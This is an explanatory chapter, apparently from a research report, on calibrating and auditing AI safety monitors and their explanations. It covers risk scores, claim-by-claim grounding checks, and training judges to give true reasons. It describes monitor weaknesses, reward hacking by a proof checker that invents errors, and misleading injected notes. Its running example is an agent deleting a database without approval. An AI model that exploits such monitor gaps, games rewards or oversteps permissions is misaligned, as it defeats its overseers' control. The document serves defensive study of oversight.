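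When an agent is about to delete a database, the user is the natural person to ask. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this, using fixed rules and a risk score. It blocks any plan that breaks two critical rules. If a plan breaks one, the monitor blocks it when the risk score is at least 75% and otherwise asks the user to confirm. On 128 artificial cases, the full system chose the right response (allow, block, confirm or revise) 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the rules alone. The risk score came from a simple statistical model with nine inputs, so the result is better evidence for the design than for the reliability of any language model's confidence.

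Low confidence alone doesn't show that a person can help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' attempts at simulated household tasks and tried several responses from the same point. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, the best response was handing over to an expert in 46% of cases and giving up in 48%, and the risk score could not be used to distinguish them. Platt scaling cut the ECE of another score, the agent's confidence, from 46.3 to 0.6 points, but decisions based on it got no better. The same problem would arise with a monitor's flags. A user can say in seconds whether they wanted the customer database deleted, but a reviewer who has to judge an agent's intent from a record that contains no evidence of it may do no better than the monitor.

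### When calibration stops holding

Calibration depends on the mix of cases. In the previous section's example, 98% of flags were correct when half the cases were bad, but only 18% were correct when 0.5% of the cases were bad. A monitor that gave every flag 98% confidence would be calibrated on the first set of cases and about 80 percentage points too confident on the second.

If only the base rate has changed, the auditor can correct for it with odds, which are the probability that a flag is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

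new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

The old odds are 45 to 1. The base-rate odds fall from 1 to about 0.005 (0.005 ÷ 0.995), so the new odds are about 0.23, or a probability of 18%.

This correction assumes that the monitor scores both bad and harmless cases as it did before. A new kind of case breaks that assumption. For example, a monitor calibrated on file deletions may have learned to give high scores to destructive commands. When the agents start sending email, the same score will correspond to a different probability that a case is bad.

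Afrin and Shihab tested such changes with language models that judged answers in eight areas, including mathematics, summarizing and code. They fitted a correction in one area and applied it in another. In their main set of 448 transfers, Platt scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction 34% of the time. Adjusting only for a changed base rate did so 49% of the time, so the areas differed in more than their base rates.

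They also proved that an operator who wants a guarantee needs labels from the new setting. Suppose every new case looks the same and gets the same score, and either 25% or 75% of the judgments are right. Without labels, no method can tell which rate is the true one, so any method must return the same number either way, and that number will be at least 25 points away from one of the two rates.

A few labels from the new area help a lot. When Afrin and Shihab fitted temperature scaling on just 16 of them, it did harm in only 9% of transfers. The average ECE was still 25 points, down from 39 with no correction. The eight judges in these tests were small open models, and each area had only 24 test cases. A single stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same pattern. Platt scaling made its scores worse on average when fitted in other areas, but improved them when fitted on 16 local labels.

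### Predicting errors from the written reason

A monitor's explanation may also help predict whether its verdict is right. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on mathematics lessons. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled what teachers were doing, such as restating a student's words or pressing for reasoning, and gave a short reason whenever they found one of six such "moves". The models produced 30,300 labels for about 10,500 different utterances, though the abstract gives 30,300 as the number of utterances.

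Trained educators had already labeled the lessons, so the team knew which model labels were wrong. The team turned each reason into a list of its words, weighted toward rarer ones. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict from the reason alone whether the label was correct. On 6,110 labels from lessons not used in training, its predictions were right 81% of the time. It identified 85% of the correct labels, and 81% of the labels it predicted to be correct were correct. These figures imply that about 46% of the labels were wrong and that the forest flagged roughly three-quarters of those.

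If a similar classifier worked equally well on the 2,440 daily flags in the running example, it would keep about 384 of the 450 correct flags and 476 of the 1,990 false alarms, raising precision from 18% to 45%. But it would reject about 66 real violations, so an operator would do better to use it to decide which flags people read first than to discard flags automatically. The classifier couldn't find missed violations if the monitor explains only its flags. The lesson study had the same limit because the models gave reasons only when they found a move.

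The classifier needs only a stable link between certain words and mistakes, so it can work even if the reasons are not faithful. Ahtisham and colleagues did not assume that they were. Wrong labels came with more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", and usually with longer reasons, while correct labels came with more words such as "because".

These patterns don't show that the models were expressing doubt. In one case, a model justified a wrong label by saying that the teacher was "clarifying the idea that the measurement might not be the whole volume". The paper treats "might not be" as a sign of uncertainty, but the words describe the student's measurement. Mismatches between a label and its explanation are easier to interpret. When a model labeled something as restating but wrote that the teacher had rephrased it, the label was more likely to be wrong, because rephrasing is a different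 move. A monitor's verdict and explanation conflict in a similar way when it passes a case but describes an unapproved deletion, and a classifier could learn to detect this.

The method's F1 score, which combines precision and the share of correct labels recognized, was 0.83 overall but only 0.48 for the move "pressing for reasoning", even with a classifier trained for that move alone. Errors by Claude 4.5 Sonnet were harder to detect than those by GPT-5 or o3. The vocabulary also came from mathematics lessons and one set of instructions, so an operator would have to train a new classifier on labeled flags and repeat the test whenever the monitor's writing style changed.

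### What 90% confidence leaves open

Like the error rates, the calibration measures don't measure whether the explanation is correct. If a monitor assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 flags and 90 are correct, it is well calibrated on those flags even if all 100 explanations describe password theft that the agent didn't commit.

Smaller gaps are realistic. In tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a good reason for 44% of its correct verdicts on a hard set. At that rate, only about 40 of the 90 correct flags would come with a good reason, so a reviewer who took 90% as the chance that the explanation was sound would be badly misled. True reasons may still be more common at high confidence, since a clear case is easier to judge and to describe. To find out, an auditor would have to check the explanations in each row of the reliability table and record how many were true.

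Confident wording is even weaker evidence. "The agent was clearly stealing passwords" contains no number that an auditor could compare with a rate of correct verdicts. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes token probabilities, stated confidence and cues in a model's behavior, and warns that one can be well calibrated when another isn't. The lesson study did turn wording into a prediction, but only by training on thousands of labeled examples, and it predicted whether the label was right.

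A monitor could instead give a separate confidence for each claim in its explanation. For the deleted database, it might give 99% to "the agent deleted the customer database" and 70% to "the user had not approved this". A reviewer would then know to check first whether the user had approved the deletion. The closest evidence comes from software. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that finer-grained scores improved calibration, and that the benefit held with Platt scaling, isotonic regression and a third method.

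Scoring each claim in an explanation separately would require a label for each claim, so an explanation with five claims could need five times the labeling. The scores are also hard to combine. If three claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 73% if they are independent, but could be anywhere from 70% to 90% if they are not. Facts that the explanation leaves out would get no score.

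Claim scores would be most useful for facts that take a person time to settle, such as whether a vague instruction amounted to approval. When the case record directly settles a claim, such as whether a deletion took place, checking the record is better than scoring the claim. An auditor would need results from experiments on the monitor before calibrating confidence in the claim that the monitor flagged the case *because of* the deletion.

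## Checking the explanation against the flagged case

An auditor tests whether an explanation is grounded by comparing its claims with the case record one at a time. Suppose the monitor flags the session with the deleted database and writes:

"At step 14, the agent ran a cleanup script that deleted the customer database. The user had only asked it to tidy up the test environment and had not approved the deletion. The agent also copied the password table to an outside server."

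The auditor splits the explanation into claims and finds the part of the record relevant to each one. A program checks the claims it can, and a second model or a person checks the rest. Each claim is then labeled supported, contradicted, or impossible to check from the record.

| Claim | Where to look | Checker | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ran a cleanup script at step 14. | Command log | Program | Supported |
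| The script deleted the customer database. | Script and the database's reply | Program | Supported |
| The user had asked only for a tidy-up of the test environment. | User's messages | Second model or person | Supported |
| The user had not approved the deletion. | All of the user's messages | Second model or person | Supported |
| The agent copied the password table to an outside server. | Script and full command log | Program, then a person | Contradicted |

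Four of the explanation's five claims are supported, but one is false, so the explanation is not grounded. An auditor who reports only the share of supported claims would score it 80%. The share of explanations with no failed claim is a better guide to how often readers will be misled.

Finally, the auditor removes the failed claim and asks whether the remaining claims still justify the verdict under the policy. Here they do, because they describe a deletion the user had not approved. The flag stands, and nobody needs to reset any passwords.

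### Splitting the text

A language model can do the splitting and usually does it well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 made sense only with the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026) reports a similar check on veterinary answers, which found mostly minor problems in 11 of 120 passages, including five small changes of meaning.

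Small changes can matter more in a monitor's explanation. If "the user had asked only for a tidy-up" becomes "the user had asked for a tidy-up", the claim would be true even if the user had also asked for the deletion. Rewriting claims so that they make sense alone can also add details. *TriQua* (2026) found that VeriScore, a tool that splits text into claims, sometimes added information that the source text did not contain. If "the agent deleted it" became "the agent deleted the production database", the auditor might blame the monitor for a detail it never wrote. The auditor should therefore keep the original sentence next to each claim.

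Claims about what moved the monitor, usually introduced by "because", go on a separate list, since the case record can't settle them.

### What a program can check

Checking an explanation is faster if the monitor cites the record in it. In Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, a tool that uses a model to read transcripts, an explanation can cite a message with a label such as [M2], which the tool turns into a link. A program can confirm that the cited message exists and that any quoted words appear in it, but not that the message means what the explanation says it means.

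Programs are also good at checking whether and when a command ran, which file it touched and whether it succeeded. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes an agent's answer that two leading language models scored at 0.85 or higher. According to the log, the agent had never retrieved the item its answer depended on, so a rule-based check scored the answer at zero. This is a single case study, but a search of the log could settle the disputed fact.

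A program's check and a model's check can disagree widely. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared them on 1,917 records of agents using tools. The program rated 20.9% of answers as grounded, while a model that read the full record rated 6.4% as grounded. They agreed on 77.6% of answers, but mainly because both rejected most of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09.

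The paper's figures imply that only about 2.5% of answers passed both the mechanical check and the model's check, so roughly 60% of the answers the model accepted had failed the mechanical check. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that the model treated passing the mechanical check as necessary but not sufficient. An auditor can't substitute either check for the other, and should have a person review a sample of the disagreements to find out which check is wrong.

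### What needs a second reader

A second model or a person has to read the messages and decide whether "get rid of anything we don't need" approves deleting a customer table, because that depends on what the phrase means.

The second reader should not see the monitor's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested models that judged whether an agent had completed its task. The judges could run code, query the database and inspect files, but on every dataset, a single cue from an earlier screening still made every judge reverse some of its correct verdicts. Hiding the verdict removes the most obvious cue, but the claim can still suggest an answer if the question repeats it. The auditor can ask the second reader "What did the user approve for deletion?" instead of "Is it true that the user had not approved the deletion?", then compare the reply with the claim.

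Second readers also make mistakes when they have no cue. *EVIDENT* (2026) tested how well a model could judge whether screen-using agents had evidence for their answers. The model agreed with human annotators on about 90% of sessions. In one error, it accepted claims about photographs that the photographs did not fully support. In another, it rejected a correct answer because the agent hadn't opened a particular page. In a third case, the step that turned screenshots into text had left out the visual details, so the later steps could not check them.

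The last kind of failure is why the auditor needs a label for claims that the record can't settle. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a written log may not fully capture what an agent did to files or a running program. A checker forced to answer yes or no must then guess from what usually happens. If the checker can inspect the system directly, it should add its findings to the case record so that the next reader can check them too.

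A model can miss problems even when it is given the whole session and told to look for them. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk where a script handled each request correctly and a program then planted one fault. In 50 sessions, the fault was an invented sentence at the end of the reply. The judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, was told to check every step. It caught only 9 of the 50 invented sentences, although it flagged all 200 sessions with faults that left the reply unchanged and none of 100 clean sessions.

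One reply ended, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the session mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the session with 92% confidence. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. The 50 cases used only four different sentences, and eight of the nine catches involved the same one, so the catch rate for invented claims in general is very uncertain. Checking each claim separately is the obvious remedy, though Mohammadi did not test it.

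### From true claims to a conclusion

The facts in an explanation can all be correct while its conclusion is wrong. The solver experiments in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* isolate the concluding step, because the verdict is already verified and the language model only has to report it.

Take the formula "x or y, and not x, and not y". It requires at least one of x and y to be true and both to be false, so it has no solution. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", and a separate program confirms the result. The model can still misreport it in two ways:

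- "The solver found the formula unsatisfiable, but it is in fact satisfiable." This passes a check on the restated verdict, which is correct.
- "The solver found the formula satisfiable, so it has a solution." This passes a check for consistency, since both halves agree.

Without interference, such errors were rare. Of the five small open models tested, only Llama reversed any conclusions, in 4 of 240 runs. When the researchers placed misleading notes in the material the models read, the models reversed the conclusion in more than half of the runs. In slightly more than half of those reversals, the model still restated the solver's verdict correctly, so a check on the restated verdict alone would have missed them. Warning the models about untrusted notes made reversals much less common but did not eliminate them. The researchers propose having a program compute the conclusion from the verified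 result and show it to the user, whatever the model writes.

An operator can partly copy this remedy. The program that displays a flag can print the monitor's recorded verdict itself, so the explanation can't misstate it. But a monitor's verdict comes without a proof, and printing it accurately doesn't make it right. A consistency check has the same weakness here as with the solver. The explanation "The agent was stealing passwords, so I flagged the session" is consistent, and only the case record shows that it is false.

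### Auditing verdicts on insecure code

The most detailed test of claim-by-claim checking comes from code security. Hu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built VERA, a system that audits the reasons language models give for calling code vulnerable or safe.

Their main example is the program with the outdated comment. It keeps a cache of entries, each with a counter of how many parts of the program still use it. To evict an entry, the program takes these steps:

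1. It looks up the entry.
2. It calls a helper function, `cache_remove`, which deletes the entry's key from an index but leaves the entry in memory.
3. It lowers the entry's counter by one and, if the counter reaches zero, frees the entry's memory.
4. It writes the entry's name to a log.

If step 3 frees the memory, step 4 reads it after the program has given it up. This is a *use-after-free* bug, which can crash a program or let an attacker take control of it. According to an incorrect comment next to step 2, the helper removes the entry itself. The model relied on that comment, so it correctly reported a use-after-free but wrongly placed the bug at the start of step 3, where the program reads the counter. A second model that judged the explanation also relied on the comment and found no error.

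#### The human audit

To see how common such errors are, two security experts read explanations from four models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol, Gemma-4-26b and Sonnet-5. The models had judged 64 pairs of functions, each consisting of a version with a use-after-free bug and its repaired version. Their verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They identified the correct type of bug in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. In 33% to 58% of pairs, they called both versions vulnerable. (The paper's text says "up to 80%", but no figure in its table of results is that high.)

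The detailed results don't support the abstract's statement that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The range of 55% to 61% given in the text is how often the models were wrong when they cited outside knowledge, such as a known security flaw. Only Sonnet-5 cited such knowledge regularly, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of what it cited was wrong. The other three models did so in at most 2% of responses, too few for the table to give an error rate.

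The experts also recorded unverifiable claims about other functions' behavior or a project's conventions in 19% to 34% of responses. For Sonnet-5, wrong citations appeared in about 27% of responses, assuming one citation per response, and unverifiable claims appeared in 34%. Together these make at most 61%, and only if no response had both problems. For the other models, the same sum is 30% or less. These percentages are shares of all responses, including those with incorrect verdicts. Based on the audit, roughly one in five to three in five responses had at least one of the two problems, depending on the model.

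#### A record that a program can read

Free text is hard for a program to check, so VERA makes the model fill in a form with four parts. For the cache program, the model's entries amounted to this:

| Part of the record | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Variables and operations | The lookup creates the entry, `cache_remove` frees it, and the program then reads its counter. |
| Changes of state | The entry goes from "allocated" to "freed" at `cache_remove`. |
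| Check for each type of bug | Use-after-free found, because the program reads a freed entry. |
| Conclusion | Vulnerable |

The form relies on an exact definition of each bug. For example, a piece of memory is unassigned, allocated or freed, and a use-after-free is any access to it in the freed state. Eight checks compare the form with the code and parts of the form with each other. To test the checks, the researchers planted errors in otherwise sound records and counted how many each check caught.

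| Question | Checker | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Does the record list the right variables and operations? | Program | 53–68% |
| Does any claim rest on an outside assumption? | Model | 20–100% |
| Does each step belong to a path that the record declares? | Program | 100% |
| Does any step rely on code that can never run? | Program | 44–91% |
| Does the sequence of steps omit a listed operation? | Program | 59–71% |
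| Does each change of state match its operation? | Program | 100% |
| Does the record treat two names for the same memory alike? | Model | 17–100% |
| Does the verdict follow from the steps? | Mostly program | 100% |

The ranges cover five types of bug and, for the two checks that rely on a model, three different models.

In the cache example, three checks expose the false cause. The list of operations omits the lines that free the memory. The claim about `cache_remove` is an outside assumption, since that function's code frees nothing. The change from "allocated" to "freed" has no matching operation. The last check would pass because "vulnerable" follows from the model's false account, so checking only for consistency would have missed the error, as in the solver example.

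An operator could design a similar form for an agent that deletes data. For each deleted item, the form would list who created it, any message cited as approving the deletion, and the command that deleted it. A violation would be any deletion of data that the agent hadn't created and no earlier message had approved. A program could confirm that the cited message exists and came before the command, so a second reader would only need to check whether the message approved the deletion.

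#### Errors behind right and wrong verdicts

The finding that errors are about as common behind correct verdicts as behind wrong ones comes from running VERA on records from six models:

| Check | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
| Declared paths | 23% | 22% |
| Code that can never run | 0% | 0% |
| Omitted steps | 31% | 31% |
| Changes of state | 39% | 39% |
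| Verdict follows from steps | 64% | 59% |

The gap is never more than 5 percentage points. The table leaves out the two checks that depend mainly on a model, because they were less reliable.

This result shows that a correct verdict gave no assurance of sound reasoning on these tasks. It may not hold for a monitor whose verdicts are much better than chance. If a model calls both versions of a function vulnerable for the same bad reason, one verdict is right and the other is wrong, so the same error is counted under both right and wrong verdicts. VERA found the same fault with the verdict check in 57% of pairs. For bugs in which a program fails to release a resource, the models flagged 75% of the faulty functions but also 73% of the safe ones. When verdicts are this close to chance, the explanations for right and wrong ones should have similar error rates.

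#### How far to trust the audit

The paper's best-known figure is that a model judging free text misses 87% of the errors VERA finds. The paper treats VERA's findings as correct, so any false alarm by VERA counts as a miss by the judge. The judge also read free-text explanations while VERA read completed forms, and an error in the form may not have been in the text. The paper's own agreement figures also suggest a lower rate, because they imply that the judge missed at most 59% to 78% of the records VERA faulted, depending on the model used as judge.

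The judge's results also depended heavily on the prompt. It reported omitted steps in 10% or 11% of explanations when given an open-ended prompt, but in 76% to 97% when the prompt listed VERA's eight questions. VERA reported them in 26% of its forms. These numbers don't measure how many steps the models actually omitted.

The tests with planted errors provide better evidence, and VERA's program-based checks raised almost no false alarms in them. But the researchers mostly planted errors in records already rated free of errors, and they excluded any errors that were already there, so the results are weak evidence about false alarms on ordinary records. The check for omitted steps caught 91.5% of planted errors according to the text, but 59% to 71% according to the detailed results.

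Two of the checks are weak with some models. With GPT-4.1 as the checker, VERA caught 20% to 47% of planted outside assumptions and 17% to 33% of errors about two names for the same memory. Mistral Large caught at least 90% of the assumptions, with false alarm rates of up to 12%. When Mistral handled all eight checks, it beat VERA's program at finding missing variables and omitted steps, catching 94% to 100% with almost no false alarms, but it raised false alarms in up to 26% of cases on other checks. An operator should therefore compare a program and a model on each check before choosing between them.

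One of the six models, Nemotron, failed to produce a readable form in 25% of attempts, and the checks can catch little when a model writes very little. VERA also receives only an excerpt of the code, so when the answer lies in a function outside the excerpt, it can do no more than issue a warning.

### Checking against a known cause

An auditor who already knows why a case is bad can use a simpler test and check whether the explanation names that cause. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond True or False* with 114 real vulnerabilities and their repaired versions. They worked out the cause of each vulnerability from the repair and the developers' discussions, and experts verified it. GPT-5 then compared the causes given by ten models with the known ones.

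Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) rested on the wrong cause. In a separate example from the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the ten models, rightly called a function vulnerable but blamed the wrong line and praised the faulty one as "good practice". The team checked GPT-5's comparisons for 400 explanations by hand. GPT-5 was wrong about 9% of the mismatches it reported and 1.5% of the matches. If those rates also hold for the correct verdicts, the corrected share of wrong causes is about 29%. An explanation passed if it named the right cause, even if it contained other false statements, so the share with any false claim could be higher.

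Li and colleagues planted errors so that they would know what was wrong with each flawed answer. For each of 2,092 questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a flawed version with one error of a chosen type: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or a missing condition. The judge had to pick the better answer and explain why in two to four sentences. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given the planted error and accepted the explanation only if it named that error. It rejected vague explanations, such as "Answer A is more accurate", and those that named a different error.

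On the full set, the evaluator accepted 622 of 700 reasons given for correct verdicts, or 89%. On the hard set, the rate ranged from 44% to 92% across the seven judges, but these figures are very uncertain. The percentages and their intervals are consistent with samples of only about 4 to 13 reasons per judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was 44%, with an interval of 11% to 78%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 83%, with an interval of 50% to 100%, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

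The evaluator was probably too strict. A person reviewed 120 of its decisions and disagreed with ten. In all ten, the evaluator had rejected a reason that the person accepted. Six of these concerned missing conditions. The reviewer worked alone and could see the evaluator's decisions, so the true level of disagreement may be higher.

Li and colleagues also multiplied each judge's share of correct verdicts by the share of those verdicts that came with good reasons. GPT-4o-mini gave good reasons for 75% of its correct verdicts on the hard set, but it was right so rarely that only 20% of all items got both a correct verdict and a good reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave both on 77% of items. An auditor can likewise report the share of bad cases that a monitor flags for a cause that is really there.

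Tests that use planted errors to check explanations also need clean counterparts. Mohammadi's smaller judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flagged 397 of 400 sessions, including every clean one. Its verdicts were useless, but it named the exact step of the fault in 222 of the 297 faulty sessions it flagged. The larger Qwen model detected 257 of the 300 faults without flagging a clean session, but named the wrong type for 74 of those 257. Some of the wrong labels were defensible because the categories overlap, but an operator who used the stated type to decide which team receives a flag would still send many of these to the wrong team.

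## Training a monitor to give true reasons

Checks such as VERA find false explanations after a monitor has written them. Training can make a monitor write fewer of them, but the usual training method isn't designed to do this. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many outputs, each receives a numerical *reward*, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds of output more likely. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that models that write a critique before choosing the better of two answers are typically rewarded only for the choice.

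Suppose an operator trains a monitor this way on the case of the deleted database. The monitor gets a reward of 1 for flagging the case whether its explanation is "The agent deleted the customer database without permission" or "The agent was stealing passwords." The reward favors the true explanation only if working it out helps the monitor reach the right verdict.

### A proof checker rewarded for invented errors

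*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built to check mathematical proofs. The checker lists the errors it finds in a proof and gives the proof a score. It gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The score is the checker's verdict and the list of errors is its explanation.

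At first, the checker's reward had two factors:

reward = format × (1 − |checker's score − expert's score|)

The format factor is 1 if the output contains the required parts and 0 otherwise. The checker could therefore get full reward on a flawed proof by matching the expert's score and inventing the errors it reports.

The team changed the training in three steps:

1. Mathematicians rated the checker's analyses. An analysis got 0 if all the errors it reported were invented and 0.5 if only some were. If all were real, it got 1, or 0.5 if its wording was inaccurate or its score didn't fit the errors.
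2. The team trained a second model to predict these ratings. This model, which the paper calls a meta-verifier, reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, then judges whether the reported errors exist and justify the score.
3. The team trained the checker again and multiplied its old reward by the second model's rating.

Suppose a proof is mostly right but divides by *x* − *y* without dealing with the case where *x* equals *y*, and an expert scores it 0.5. Here are four possible analyses, all in the right format:

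| Errors reported | Checker's score | Score factor | Quality rating | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The missing case | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The missing case and an invented error | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only an invented error | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The old reward is the same for every analysis with the right score, while the new one depends on whether the errors an analysis reports are real. The last row shows a side effect. The rating rules cover only reported errors, so an analysis that reports none counts as accurate even if the proof has obvious flaws. As a result, an analysis that overlooks the missing case now gets a higher reward than one that gives the right score for an invented reason.

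Suppose a monitor can only flag or pass a case. A correct pass earns one point, but a correct flag earns one only if the monitor also names the true reason. Let *p* be the probability that a case is bad, and *q* the probability that the monitor would name the true reason if it is. Flagging then earns *p* × *q* on average and passing earns 1 − *p*, so flagging earns more only when *p* is above 1 ÷ (1 + *q*). That threshold is 67% if the monitor would find the true reason half the time, compared with 50% if only verdicts were rewarded. Training could therefore teach a monitor to pass suspicious cases that it can't explain, so an operator should compare miss rates before and after training.

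In DeepSeek's test on held-out proofs, the average quality rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

The second model produced these ratings, which were also part of the reward. Their rise from 0.85 to 0.96 therefore shows that training increased what it rewarded, but is weaker evidence that the reported errors were real. If every rating was 0, 0.5 or 1, an average of 0.96 could mean that 4% of analyses scored 0 for reporting only invented errors, or that 8% scored 0.5 for a lesser fault. For an average of 0.85, the corresponding figures are 15% and 30%. Analyses that report no errors usually get full marks, so invented errors could be more common among the analyses that do report errors than these averages suggest.

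### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

Whether a proof contains an error can usually be settled, but many judges have to decide less clear-cut questions, such as which of two answers is more helpful. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used people's reasons as the standard for such questions. They took 1,000 comparisons in which reviewers had chosen an answer and explained why. GPT-5 split the reviewers' comments into three to seven specific points per comparison and dropped vague ones. Each judge had to list five reasons, the most important first, and then choose an answer. Another model matched the judge's reasons to the reviewers' points, using each reason at most once, and scored every match from 0 to 1. The judge's agreement with the reviewers is the sum of these scores divided by the number of reviewers' points, averaged over all comparisons.

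In one case, a user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The reviewers made four points, including that one answer never named the product and exceeded the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and the larger o3, chose the answer that the reviewers preferred. But o3-mini's explanation cited the answer's emojis and its heading, which described the ads as "Under 100 Characters", as strengths, and matched none of the reviewers' points. o3's explanation matched three, including the missing name and the broken limit.

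Among the 19 models tested, o3-mini chose about as accurately as o3, but its agreement with the reviewers' reasons was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was also nearly as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, but its agreement was much lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on agreement.

A score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of a judge's reasons were false, because true reasons that the reviewers left out earn no credit, and the reviewers could be wrong. The score also can't show whether a reason was faithful. The paper calls right choices for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model behaves well in training while concealing other goals, but nothing in the comparisons shows concealment. o3-mini may really have based its choice on emojis, in which case its explanation was poor but faithful.

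Across the 19 models, accuracy and agreement generally rose together, which counts against a strong claim that good verdicts and good reasons are independent. An operator can expect a more accurate monitor to give better reasons on average, but o3-mini was a clear exception, so the operator still has to test the particular model. The measure seems fairly stable. The scores barely changed when a different model did the matching, and judges ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing comparisons that other people had annotated (rank correlation 0.85).

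Wang and colleagues then trained two open Qwen3 models with a reward that multiplied two factors. One was 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. The other was *average precision*, which is higher when the reasons that match the reviewers' points come near the top of the judge's list. Suppose the reviewers made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The share of reasons that match so far is 1 at the first reason and 2/3 at the third. Dividing the sum by the reviewers' four points gives (1 + 2/3) ÷ 4 = 0.42. If the same two reasons came fourth and fifth, the factor would be (1/4 + 2/5) ÷ 4 = 0.16.

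For comparison, the team trained the same models with a reward for the choice alone:

| | Before training | Choice only | Choice × reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reviewers' reasons | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Agreement on creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

Rewarding only the choice made the reasons worse. During training, this method and the one that also rewarded reasons earned nearly the same reward for right choices. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model stopped checking evidence because easier cues worked almost as well. Rewarding reasons also improved the choices. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, the larger model chose correctly 82.0% of the time, against 75.7% with the choice-only reward.

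The improvement in reasons hardly carried over to creative writing, where agreement rose by only about one point, although the new reward prevented the fall to 17%. A monitor trained to explain deletions might likewise explain suspicious emails no better than before. Rewarding reasons alone failed because the model then made choices that contradicted its reasons.

### Counting a rejection only if it finds the real error

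Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, checked explanations against known errors, as Lu and colleagues did with code vulnerabilities, using 888 proofs written by language models. Experts separated fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. They read each proof to the end because the first error often isn't the one that makes the proof invalid.

Kong and colleagues scored 11 models as proof checkers in two ways. The simpler score counts an invalid proof as caught if the checker rejects it. The stricter score also requires the checker's explanation to agree with the experts about the error. These are the results for four of the models on invalid proofs:

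| Checker | Rejected the proof | Also explained the error correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% |

The average for all 11 models fell by 12.3 percentage points, from about 57% to 45%, so roughly one in five correct rejections had a wrong or inadequate explanation. The share was 25% for GPT-5.5 and 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, which rejected far fewer invalid proofs. Scores on valid proofs hardly changed because they contain no fatal error to find.

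Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared the explanations with the experts' notes, and its ratings agreed with experts' assessments 96.7% of the time. When it checked proofs itself, it correctly explained the error in only 32.0% of the invalid ones. It could grade explanations well because the notes already identified the error.

The team also used these grades as a reward. When they trained a 35-billion-parameter model, Intern-S2-Preview, on verdicts alone, the share of invalid proofs it rejected rose from 51.6% to 67.3%. When the reward also covered the explanation, the share rose to 72.1%. Both trained versions accepted about 66% of valid proofs, down from 76.1% before training, so the second increase didn't come from being stricter with valid proofs. But the test had only 94 proofs, so the 4.8-point gap amounts to at most five of them. These figures also count only verdicts, so they don't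 show how many explanations improved.

### Catching more bugs and inventing more

OpenAI had already encountered invented errors in code review. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and described each one. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, noting which caught the planted bug and which raised false or trivial problems. The team trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall ratings, and trained CriticGPT to get high scores from it.

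The reward therefore depended on the text of the critique. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed code without AI help. It invented problems less often than ChatGPT, but far more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one.

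McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off after training. They generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest total:

total = predicted rating + length bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus selected longer critiques, which identified more real problems but also more spurious ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced better ones than any bonus setting did, because they removed many false claims while keeping most of the reports of real bugs.

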